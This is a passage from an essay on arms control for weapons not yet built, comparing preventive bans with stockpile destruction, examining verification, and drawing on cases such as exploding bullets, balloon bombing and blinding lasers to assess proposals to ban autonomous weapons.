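# Arms control for weapons not yet built: prohibition, stockpile destruction and verification

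## Giving up a weapon and agreeing never to make it

In arms control, states restrict the weapons they develop, build, hold or use, usually by mutual agreement. Disarmament is the part of arms control that eliminates weapons altogether. Most well-known agreements cover weapons that armies already had when the talks began, such as nuclear missiles, nerve gas and landmines. A smaller group covers weapons that nobody had yet fielded, and the states that join promise not to field them.

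Stockpile elimination is the declared, supervised destruction of weapons a state already owns. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, abolished US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, then destroyed them. A preventive ban prohibits a weapon before it has been fielded or widely used. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that adds weapons by protocol, banned the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had used one in war, and the protocol did not require states to destroy anything. Proposals to restrict advanced AI or autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) borrow from both models, often without distinguishing between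 them.

### Where in a weapon's life an agreement acts

A weapon passes through research, development, testing, production, stockpiling, deployment and use, and negotiators have intervened at nearly every stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of attempts from antiquity onwards, places nonproliferation agreements earliest in this sequence because they keep the underlying technology away from states that lack it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, all parties but five renounce nuclear weapons and keep access to civilian nuclear power. Arms control agreements usually leave research unrestricted.

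Test bans apply a little later in a weapon's development. A state that may not explode a nuclear device can still design one, but with less assurance that it will work. The conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions outlaw production and stockpiling. Under the strategic arms treaties, Washington and Moscow capped the number of their missiles but kept making them. Other treaties ban weapons only in certain places, such as orbit or the seabed.

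The oldest modern bans prohibit only use. Their weakness is that the forbidden weapon is still in the arsenal when war starts. Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare took effect, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if another state broke it. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint over gas, submarines and the bombing of cities would have been easier if militaries had entered their wars without the means for such attacks. That is plausible, but the bans on using expanding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held on the battlefield.

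The table below lists the main agreements by date of signature or adoption. It draws on Scharre and Lamberth's inventory and, for the last column, on *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

| Agreement | Did the weapon exist? | What states may not do | Must they destroy stocks? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | Yes, newly invented | Use explosive or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams | No | Nobody |
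| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Yes; armies used gas in the First World War | Use chemical or bacteriological weapons | No | Nobody at first; a UN mechanism since the 1980s |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Yes, but not in orbit | Station weapons of mass destruction in space | No | States themselves, with visits to installations on the moon |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, in five recognised states | Acquire nuclear weapons (all parties but those five) | No | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
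| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Yes, but not on the seabed | Place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | No | States themselves, with recourse to the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972; ended 2002 | Yes, in early versions | Deploy missile defences beyond set limits | Only those beyond the limits | Each party, with its own satellites and sensors |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Develop, produce or stockpile them | Yes | No inspectorate; complaints go to the Security Council |
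| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 | Mostly a future prospect | Use changes to the environment as a weapon | No | No inspectorate; complaints go to the Security Council |
| INF Treaty, 1987; ended 2019 | Yes | Possess ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Yes, all | The two parties, on site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Develop, produce, stockpile or use them | Yes | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
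| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Within technical reach; not used in war | Use lasers designed to blind permanently | No | Nobody |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996; not in force | Yes | Test nuclear explosives | No | A treaty organisation with a worldwide monitoring system |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yes | Use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines | Yes | States report yearly to the UN; campaign groups monitor |
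| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Yes | Use, produce, stockpile or transfer them | Yes | States report; no inspectorate |
| New START, 2010; expired 2026 | Yes | Deploy strategic nuclear arms above set limits | Only the excess, by destruction or conversion | The two parties, on site |

How many of these count as preventive is a matter of judgment. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, treats the laser protocol as the major exception to a rule that bans follow demonstrated harm in war. Scharre and Lamberth apply the word "preemptive" more broadly, including to the early bullet bans and the CCW's 1980 rule against weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. The group is small by either count, and its entries in the last column contain little.

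### Two different duties

Elimination starts with weapons that already exist. A state makes a declaration, its formal account of the weapons, sites and activities that an agreement covers. The first declaration becomes the baseline, and inspectors may visit to confirm it. Later declarations should show the number of weapons falling on schedule, and outsiders can watch each act of destruction. Progress can be measured and the task can be completed. By Scharre and Lamberth's count, states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines since the signing of the Mine Ban Treaty, and 158 states had finished the task and held none by 2016.

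A promise never to build a weapon is not fulfilled on any particular day, and nobody can witness a weapon not being made. A state can only declare that it has none, and an honest state and a cheating one will submit the same declaration. The promise also has to hold every year, including after the technology has become cheaper and the government that signed has left office.

Because a preventive ban is complete, it does have one advantage for verification. UNIDIR points out that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single specimen proves a violation. The INF negotiators agreed to eliminate all the missiles partly for this reason. If the treaty had permitted a small force, the parties would have had to determine whether each missile photographed by satellite was a legal one. But the INF inspectors knew what the missile looked like and which factories had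 made it. Anyone looking for a weapon that has never existed has no list of places to search, and anyone who finds a specimen must then persuade others that it is the weapon the treaty prohibits.

The two duties also overlap. Once a state has destroyed its last chemical weapon, its obligation under the Chemical Weapons Convention becomes a promise not to make another. Other states still know more about what to monitor than they would under a preventive ban, because years of declarations have left a record of plants and production methods.

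### What checking consists of

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations. It usually begins with the state's declaration, which can be wrong in two ways. A state may report 400 shells at a depot that holds 450, or it may leave the depot out. Specialists call a declaration correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by counting what is at the declared site, but to test completeness they have to search for things nobody has mentioned. That search is almost all of the work in verifying a promise not to build a weapon.

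Routine on-site inspections follow a timetable known to the host. Short-notice inspections leave less time to hide things, and random selection achieves more deterrence with fewer visits. A challenge inspection follows an allegation of cheating, which makes it politically awkward, and UNIDIR found in 2003 that states had seldom requested one. Monitoring can also be continuous. Under the INF Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I, 1991), each side stationed people and equipment permanently at the other's missile production facilities.

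States also check each other's compliance from outside through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. UNIDIR notes that diplomats use the phrase as a euphemism for everything an intelligence service can learn. The ABM Treaty relied on these means, and START I made them more effective by requiring each side, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos so that the other could count what was inside by satellite. The method works well for large, stationary objects outdoors.

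Much of the relevant equipment is neither large nor obviously military. A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications, as a chemical plant or a uranium enrichment facility does. Inspectors must therefore judge the purpose of equipment that is permitted to be there. For this reason, the IAEA assesses capabilities rather than intentions. It spends heavily on checking civilian nuclear sites in a great many countries, though only a tiny minority of those countries are likely to cheat.

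UNIDIR proposes judging a verification system by whether it has a reasonable chance, rather than a certainty, of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for other states to act. Breakout is a rapid move from compliance to possession of the forbidden weapon, and the faster a state can do it, the faster others have to detect it. An annual inspection may be enough for a weapon that takes three years to build, but it is close to useless for one that takes a week.

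### How much checking states have accepted

Researchers at Uppsala University have tried to measure this. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which the centre first released in June 2024 and extended a year later. In April 2026 about 60 professionals, young researchers and students spent two days working with it. From that event, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements dating from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

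- verified compliance, where an inspecting body has access rights and can confirm what states report;
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody confirms it;
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism follows;
- no oversight at all.

The last level has the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. States have almost stopped making new agreements with verified compliance. Wan and colleagues count 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

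These results come from a two-day exercise published as a blog post, and they need some care. The post's heading refers to 40% of regulated weapons, but the figure is a share of agreements, so a minor regional accord counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The post also describes verification as the work of an independent body like the IAEA, but mostly the parties inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same database and found 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and in 53% of the multilateral ones. Independent bodies run about a fifth of all the mechanisms, although they run 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections.

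An agreement without oversight will not necessarily fail either. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, yet it did a good deal to keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way of seeing what their rivals do, and that formal inspection is only one way. Soldiers notice a gas attack but not work in a laboratory, so the 40% figure is more worrying for bans on development than for bans on use.

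*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a third product of the same event, scores the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. The team chose the weights itself, so only large gaps in the scores mean much. START I scores 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, far above the Biological Weapons Convention at 19, the Antarctic Treaty at 17 and the Seabed Treaty at 14. The team attributes this gap to politics, since two rivals of equal strength each had the motive and the means to demand access. Politics is surely part of the explanation, but the three highest-scoring treaties also cover missiles and launchers that existed and could be counted, while two of the three lowest-scoring treaties keep weapons out of places where there were none.

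The fourth-highest score, 49 for the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, does not fit this pattern. Iran had no bomb to declare, but it had centrifuges and enriched uranium, and the negotiators set limits on those. A promise not to build a weapon can therefore have a baseline, provided that the weapon depends on an ingredient scarce enough to count.

### What software changes

Both duties are harder to apply to software. Elimination works if a destroyed weapon is gone and replacing it takes money and time, but a program can be copied in seconds for almost nothing. A state that deletes a program in front of inspectors may have another copy in a different building, and the inspectors don't know how many copies existed to begin with.

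A promise not to build a weapon is hard to verify when the forbidden feature may not be visible. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a "smart" bomb or missile can look the same as a "dumb" one, since the difference lies in the algorithm. Even inspectors who read the code learn only what was installed that day. After they leave, the owner can update the code across a whole fleet far more easily than anyone could build more missiles or a new enrichment plant. The owner could therefore acquire the banned capability in about the time an update takes. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that intrusive inspection will remain a weak remedy unless someone solves this problem.

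Dual use is also a bigger problem for weapons not yet built. An enrichment plant has few possible purposes, whereas technologies such as AI are used as readily in logistics, communications and commerce as in targeting, and often enable weapons without being weapons themselves. Project Ploughshares prefers the term "omni-use" for such technologies.

AI-enabled weapons still have some physical parts that can be counted. A drone has an airframe and a payload, and AI systems run on specialised chips that only a few firms and countries could make in 2022. Scharre and Lamberth thought that states might restrict these chips through a nonproliferation regime if a few key actors continued to control production and the forbidden capability depended on the chips. They also warned that computing was becoming more efficient, so developers might eventually need fewer chips.

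## Deciding whether to ban a weapon before it exists

Before a weapon enters service, no army relies on it and few officials have a career invested in it, so governments can renounce it cheaply. They also have to guess what it would do. David Collingridge described this bind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a society can control a technology most easily while it knows too little about the harms to justify the effort, and by the time it knows enough, control has become slow and expensive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, applies the dilemma to weapons. (The blog's posts do not state the organisation's own position.)

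People who argue for banning a weapon before it exists usually cite landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigns against both began around 1970, according to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015), a survey by an American military lawyer. Treaties banning them followed in 1997 and 2008 respectively, but the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in the weapons, have resisted both treaties.

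Poison gas supports the opposite view, that it can help to wait until a weapon has been used. In 1914 no general knew whether gas could break a stalemate, so both sides tried it. By Scharre and Lamberth's figures, it killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. They think this experience largely explains why armies with tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War left it almost unused on the battlefield. But waiting was risky, because if gas had won battles in 1915, a ban would have been harder to get.

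### Exploding and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, to blow up ammunition wagons. A version modified in 1867 also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia offered to give the bullet up if other states did the same, and in 1868 convened a conference in St Petersburg. Nineteen states signed the resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. They renounced any explosive or inflammable projectile under 400 grams, roughly the weight of a 30 mm shell. The preamble describes this as the limit at which "the necessities of war ought to yield to the requirements of humanity".

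The motives for the ban were more self-interested than the preamble suggested. Russia may have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the bullet widely. Britain had a small army for the size of its empire and hoped that better weapons would compensate. It secured a clause limiting the ban to wars between signatories, which left it free to fire explosive bullets in its colonies.

Within thirty years of the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets, Britain was making a new bullet that the declaration's wording did not cover. British soldiers had complained that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once, so a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. When critics raised the declaration in Parliament in 1898, the government answered that the bullet did not explode. That was true, but it was a poor answer to the charge that Britain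 had ignored the declaration's purpose. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullet in openly racist terms, claiming that colonial enemies kept charging after two or three ordinary hits. The conference banned it anyway, partly because it resembled the exploding bullet. Several delegations also expected only Britain to lose by the ban. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, mainly to protect its reputation.

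Only the first of these bans came early. In 1868 one army had a working exploding bullet, and none had used it widely. By 1899 British troops had fired expanding bullets in colonial wars, including at Omdurman, so that year's declaration banned a weapon already in service. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, adds that the soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also tended to expand on impact. The 1868 declaration made the 1899 ban easier by supplying an agreed principle and an obvious comparison.

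The 400-gram limit is outdated. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, armies now routinely fire tracer rounds, small grenades and, against equipment, explosive rounds. These all weigh less than 400 grams, so they are technically illegal. But armies have still mostly refrained from using bullets meant to explode inside a person.

### Bombs from balloons

The 1899 conference also banned the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons "and other methods of similar nature". A balloon could drift over a town but could not hit a particular target, so the delegates feared indiscriminate bombardment. They limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable airships that could aim better. Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Spain and China were among the states that ratified it, but Britain refused. Lord Wolseley, one of Britain's senior soldiers, had urged the armed forces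 to explore bombing from balloons, again to make up for small numbers.

By 1907, when the ban came up for renewal, the positions had reversed. The Wright brothers had flown in 1903, and France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and expected to gain from it. Britain now supported the ban because it had begun to fear that aircraft would undermine the protection its navy provided. The conference agreed to renew the ban, but Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia were among the earlier parties that did not ratify the renewal. He says the 1907 declaration is technically still in force but had no significant effect on later bombing.

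The delegates also adopted a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". From then on negotiators mostly tried to limit the targets that aircraft could attack rather than the aircraft themselves. An Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. About a month into the First World War a German zeppelin attacked Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians.

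Governments changed their minds between 1899 and 1907 because they had learned who stood to gain from the weapon. They had no new evidence of harm, since nobody had bombed a city from the air in that time. In 1899 the weapon was nearly useless, and no state could be sure of leading in its development. Such ignorance helps negotiators, because states give up an advantage more readily when they cannot tell whose it would be. Collingridge's dilemma leaves out this benefit. The expiry date then required states to decide again just as they were finding out who would gain.

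### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed banning blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, a report in the trade magazine Laser Focus World. The main campaign began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland brought a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference and then raised the matter at the UN General Assembly. Most governments dismissed the weapon as science fiction. The ICRC kept the subject under discussion by holding four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, with laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists, soldiers and lawyers.

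A campaign to ban a weapon before it is used cannot point to its victims. In 1899 the American delegate Alfred Mahan opposed a ban on gas shells because nobody could yet prove them cruel, and governments in the 1980s showed similarly little concern about blinding lasers. The ICRC therefore pointed to the victims of another weapon. It published photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War and, in 1994, a pamphlet entitled *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*. Human Rights Watch and organisations working with blind people joined the campaign.

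To persuade defence ministries, the campaigners also argued that blinding lasers would spread, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), which reconstructs their case from the conference records. A blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and be easy to carry. The ICRC's experts thought rich countries could keep the weapon to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years, after which their own soldiers would face it. The experts also expected repressive governments and terrorists to acquire it.

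The United States was one of the main opponents of a ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that US military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was legal. The army had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War without using them, and military laboratories were working on other projects. In early 1995 two blinding laser weapons suitable for use against people appeared in sales advertisements, and ministries that had thought the problem was decades away began to take it seriously. Later that year the US defence secretary, William Perry, announced that his department had prohibited the use of lasers to blind. The department cancelled its research programme shortly before the next round of talks.

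The CCW's first Review Conference, held in Vienna, adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the conference had two main tasks and completed only this one; it failed to agree on stricter rules for landmines, which armies already owned in large numbers.

The protocol forbids states to use or transfer a narrow class of weapon, which the ICRC describes as lasers "specifically designed" to permanently destroy "unenhanced vision", whether that is their only purpose in combat or one of several. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses, so a laser built to burn out a gunsight is legal even if a soldier is looking through it. The ban also excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of a laser's legitimate military use, although states must take all feasible precautions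 against it. The protocol allows lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment, which the United States had insisted on keeping.

Oddly, an armed force may lawfully use a laser to kill a sailor but may not design one to blind him. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, a commentary on a $40 million laser that the US Navy had mounted on a ship, makes this point. The ICRC had argued that a blinded person can hardly work or live independently and that no device can restore sight. The commentary objects that this argument undervalues disabled people's lives and that medical advances may make it out of date. The second objection applies to early bans generally. A ban based on a medical or technical fact may stay in force after the fact has changed, and soldiers may then have to use a deadlier weapon where a milder one would do.

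### How far anyone had built these weapons

The laser protocol is the best of the three examples of a preventive ban, but the weapon was already well past the design stage. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), a news agency report from the Vienna conference, lists eight countries that campaigners believed were researching it, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Watts cites reports that the US Army alone had at least ten laser weapons in development, though he thinks they were meant mainly to defeat optical equipment, not to blind people.

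One reported case complicates the claim that nobody had used blinding lasers before they were banned. Ratnasabapathy describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who lost his sight after a flash from an Iraqi bunker, and reports that the ICRC counted him among the first known victims of blinding lasers. Yet in a July 1998 press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC celebrated the first weapon since 1868 to be outlawed before deployment on the battlefield. The two statements are compatible if the Iraqi device was a laser made for some other purpose, but the soldier's story does not establish whether it was.

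None of these bans dealt only with a weapon that did not yet exist. Russia had its exploding bullet, Britain had used expanding ones, armies had flown balloons since the eighteenth century, and companies had blinding lasers to sell. The only machine that did not yet exist was the aeroplane in 1899, and the declaration that might have covered it lapsed before aeroplanes mattered. The precedents therefore support banning a weapon that somebody has demonstrated but nobody yet depends on, and offer very little evidence about banning one that exists only in forecasts.

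### Lasers as a model for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch wrote its 2015 paper with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to persuade CCW delegates to ban "fully autonomous weapons", which it defined as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argued that the two debates shared five concerns:

- Critics of both weapons appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies.
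- Both weapons threatened civilians.
- Both were likely to be cheap and to spread to governments and armed groups that ignore the law.
- Lawyers disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them, and a specific treaty would end the argument.
- States feared that a ban would also cost them useful technology. After 1995 they went on using lasers to guide weapons, and doctors used them to correct eyesight.

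The paper admitted that autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in two ways. A blinding laser is a single kind of weapon that would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might transform it. Human Rights Watch concluded that these differences made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same differences. Crootof, a law professor who had studied past weapons bans, combined her findings with those of Watts into a list of twelve traits of successful bans. She thought only one of them, public campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

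| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Crootof on autonomous weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|
| the weapon is ineffective | Uniquely effective where people cannot survive or react fast enough |
| armies have other means to the same end | Not in those situations |
| the weapon is familiar and its effects well understood | Novel; no other weapon acts as independently |
| earlier rules cover it or something similar | No related regulation |
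| it is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Significant potential for disruption |
| no armed force has integrated it | Already in development and in use |
| it causes superfluous injury | Not necessarily, since most are delivery systems |
| it is inherently indiscriminate | No; armies can use it with discrimination |
| it is notorious enough to mobilise campaigners | Yes |
| enough states are committed to regulating it | Most states developing it are uninterested or opposed |
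| the ban is clear and narrow | No agreed line between existing systems and "fully" autonomous ones |
| others can identify violations | Extremely difficult, because autonomy is hidden |

The ban on blinding lasers did much better. Governments knew what they were giving up, the ban was narrow, and a legal substitute existed. US forces in Iraq later used "dazzlers", lasers that blind only temporarily. Crootof thought that autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which rulers and states had tried and failed to ban. She still proposed regulating them through a framework convention, with later protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

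One in twelve is less damning than it sounds, because the traits overlap. A weapon that is effective, irreplaceable and disruptive fails three tests for much the same reason. The two sides were also partly discussing different weapons. Crootof counted any weapon that could select and engage targets independently, some of which were in service, while Human Rights Watch meant a more advanced kind, which it said did not yet exist.

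But her main criticism is right. Human Rights Watch explained why a ban would be desirable but said much less about why the states with the most to lose would accept one. The possibility that a weapon might transform warfare makes a ban urgent for a humanitarian organisation, but it also gives military commanders a reason to refuse one. The laser precedent is weaker still because the protocol required its parties to give up so little. Stigma may have helped keep blinding lasers off the battlefield, even among states that never joined, as Human Rights Watch suggests, but armies would probably not have wanted many of them anyway.

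### What predicts success

Crootof drew on Watts's list of traits and counted seven, but his article lists six. The first is effectiveness, which he divides into the ability to reach enemies an army otherwise could not and the power to win outright. Incendiary weapons cause terrible injuries, but they reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have agreed only to limit their use near civilians. Weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect gave no comparable advantage, and states banned them easily.

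Watts's other factors are novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Medical compatibility means whether field hospitals can treat the wounds; states have more readily banned weapons whose wounds doctors cannot treat. Powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons that threaten their position, but Watts finds that they nearly always fail. Notoriety can overcome other obstacles to a ban, as it did when campaigners turned opinion against landmines.

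A weapon's novelty is a poor predictor of whether states will accept limits on it. States accepted early limits on gas, germ weapons and bombing from the air, but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons, and took years to accept one on lasers. Deployment matters more, as states have been somewhat more willing to restrict weapons they had not yet fielded. Watts calls this link tenuous, however, because states seldom field a weapon that plainly breaks the law.

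Scharre and Lamberth separate whether arms control is desirable from whether it is feasible. It is desirable to states when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. It is feasible when the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, armies can keep to it in wartime, each side can see whether the other is complying, and few states have to agree. Separating the two helps explain why a ban can fail even when states want it, which a single list of conditions can obscure. Before 1914, many governments sincerely wanted to spare cities from bombing, but the rule they chose was hard to keep once aircraft were flying.

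Scharre and Lamberth note that a new weapon has no defenders inside the armed forces, which makes an early ban easier. But its value and its horror are both unknown, and states may be reluctant to give up something that could prove decisive. Scharre and Lamberth advise negotiators to base early bans on a weapon's purpose rather than on technical details. The laser protocol, which defines the banned devices by what they are designed to do, has lasted better than the 400-gram limit. The drawback is that outsiders cannot measure a designer's intention the way they can weigh a shell.

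### Choosing the moment

The ICRC blog post argues that the best time to ban a weapon is the moment of "viability", when a version fit for battle is imminent but nobody has used it. By then governments can no longer dismiss the weapon as science fiction, and campaigners can use the fear that it will spread to press for a ban. The laser campaign fits this account well, since nearly a decade of effort achieved little until the advertisements of 1995.

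That is one case, however, and the balloon ban points the other way. By 1907 military aircraft were close to viable, and several leading states no longer wanted a ban because they could see how aircraft would help them. Imminence makes a ban easier to agree when the weapon looks nasty and replaceable, but harder when it looks decisive. The moment is also hard to recognise in advance. The post expresses doubt that anyone can give a definitive date for autonomous weapons, where a software update might carry a system across the threshold unannounced.

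If nobody can time a ban reliably, some may fail because they come too early. There is a good case that such failures do no lasting damage, because later negotiators can build on them. The 1899 bullet ban grew out of the 1868 declaration. The early rules on bombing failed in both world wars, but governments still felt they had to justify their raids by the standard those rules set. France justified bombing German factories in 1915 by saying that the factories made poison gas. Jurists drafted fuller rules of air warfare in 1923. No state formally adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a 1963 judgment on the atomic bombings. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed rules for attacking ground targets from the air.

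This argument has force, but it is hard to test. Governments might well have written the 1977 rules after the Second World War even if nobody had met in 1899. Any benefit also took 78 years to arrive, and air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the meantime. Agreed restrictions do not always last either, as the end of the ABM and INF treaties shows. A failed attempt has some value for later lawyers, but it should not count as a success in deciding whether a ban would work.

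### Do autonomous weapons still not exist?

Human Rights Watch's 2015 paper assumed that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" and were years, but not decades, away. Crootof disputed this at the time. Reports have since described Ukrainian drones that may have attacked without human oversight, and the campaigners have changed their position. On 12 November 2026, days before a CCW Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) issued a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots. In it, Amnesty's Carolyn Horn called autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and cited growing reports of testing and deployment.

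The statement names no particular weapon or battle, so it is weak evidence of how far deployment has gone, but it is good evidence that the leading advocates no longer present their proposal as a ban on weapons that do not exist. They now ask for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, which is closer to what Crootof recommended in 2015. A prohibition could still be preventive for types that no army has fielded. For the rest, landmines are the better comparison, because campaigners had to persuade states to give up weapons they already had.

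### A checklist, applied to autonomous weapons

These questions draw on the cases and lists of factors above. As of late 2026, most of the answers count against banning autonomous weapons as a single class.

1. **Would the weapon do something that armies cannot do another way?** Yes, where people cannot survive or react in time. A ban would still leave armies their remotely piloted drones, but these are no substitute where speed is the point.
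2. **Do the leading states already expect to gain from it?** Yes. The United States, China and Russia are all investing, and Washington has consistently opposed a legal ban. This resembles the position on aircraft in 1907 more than the position on lasers in 1995.
3. **Is it already in service?** Some systems are, on any broad definition. A ban limited to types not yet fielded would meet less resistance.
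4. **Can the text describe what is wrong with the weapon without predicting the technology?** Possibly. "Without meaningful human control" describes a purpose and would not become obsolete as quickly as a weight limit. States have not agreed what it means.
5. **Can campaigners make the harm vivid?** Only in part. They have attracted wide attention, but the weapons wound people in the same way as weapons that humans operate, so there is no equivalent of the photographs of blinded soldiers.
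6. **If the attempt fails, will it leave anything useful?** Probably. CCW experts have drafted "elements for an instrument", and later negotiators could start from those if a disaster or a disappointing weapon changed governments' minds.

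## Defining a weapon that nobody has made

The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty could examine existing mines. They prohibited any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". As Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) notes, this excludes mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions look like simple prohibitions but contain complicated exceptions in their definitions. Drafters can write such exceptions when they know which types of the weapon exist.

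Negotiators drafting a preventive ban have to guess which feature of the weapon will still be recognisable once somebody builds it. Since 1899 they have tried defining weapons by the device itself, by its purpose, by the place where it may not go, by an open category to be filled in later talks, and by what the weapon does.

### By device: gas shells in 1899

The Hague Peace Conference that dealt with expanding bullets and balloons also banned gas shells, which no army then had in service. States promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

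Mahan, the American delegate, objected that nobody had shown gas shells to be cruel or tested them properly, so the conference was voting in ignorance. He also thought it illogical to protect soldiers from suffocation by gas when a torpedo could lawfully drown several hundred sailors. The United States never joined the declaration. Mahan was right about the evidence, but requiring such evidence before prohibiting a weapon would rule out every preventive ban.

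The delegates had expected gas to be delivered in shells. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the opposing trenches. A cylinder is not a projectile, and Scharre and Lamberth describe this as a loophole that Germany exploited. The words "sole object" left another loophole. In October 1914, German guns had fired shells containing both shrapnel and an irritant powder, so spreading the irritant was not the shells' only purpose.

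A better definition might not have kept gas out of the war. Both sides later fired large numbers of true gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. The early limits on submarines also collapsed, even though, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, states had no trouble defining a submarine. A loophole mainly helps a government that already wants to break a ban, by giving its lawyers an argument. States closed the declaration's loophole in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which applies to poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivers them.

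### By purpose: germs and chemicals

Chemists and biologists can always make something new, so any list of forbidden substances goes out of date. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions therefore use a general purpose criterion, which bans any agent held for hostile purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to hold germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes.

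The rule was tested in March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, and none were then on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. They were still illegal weapons, because attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. States added them to the lists only in November 2019.

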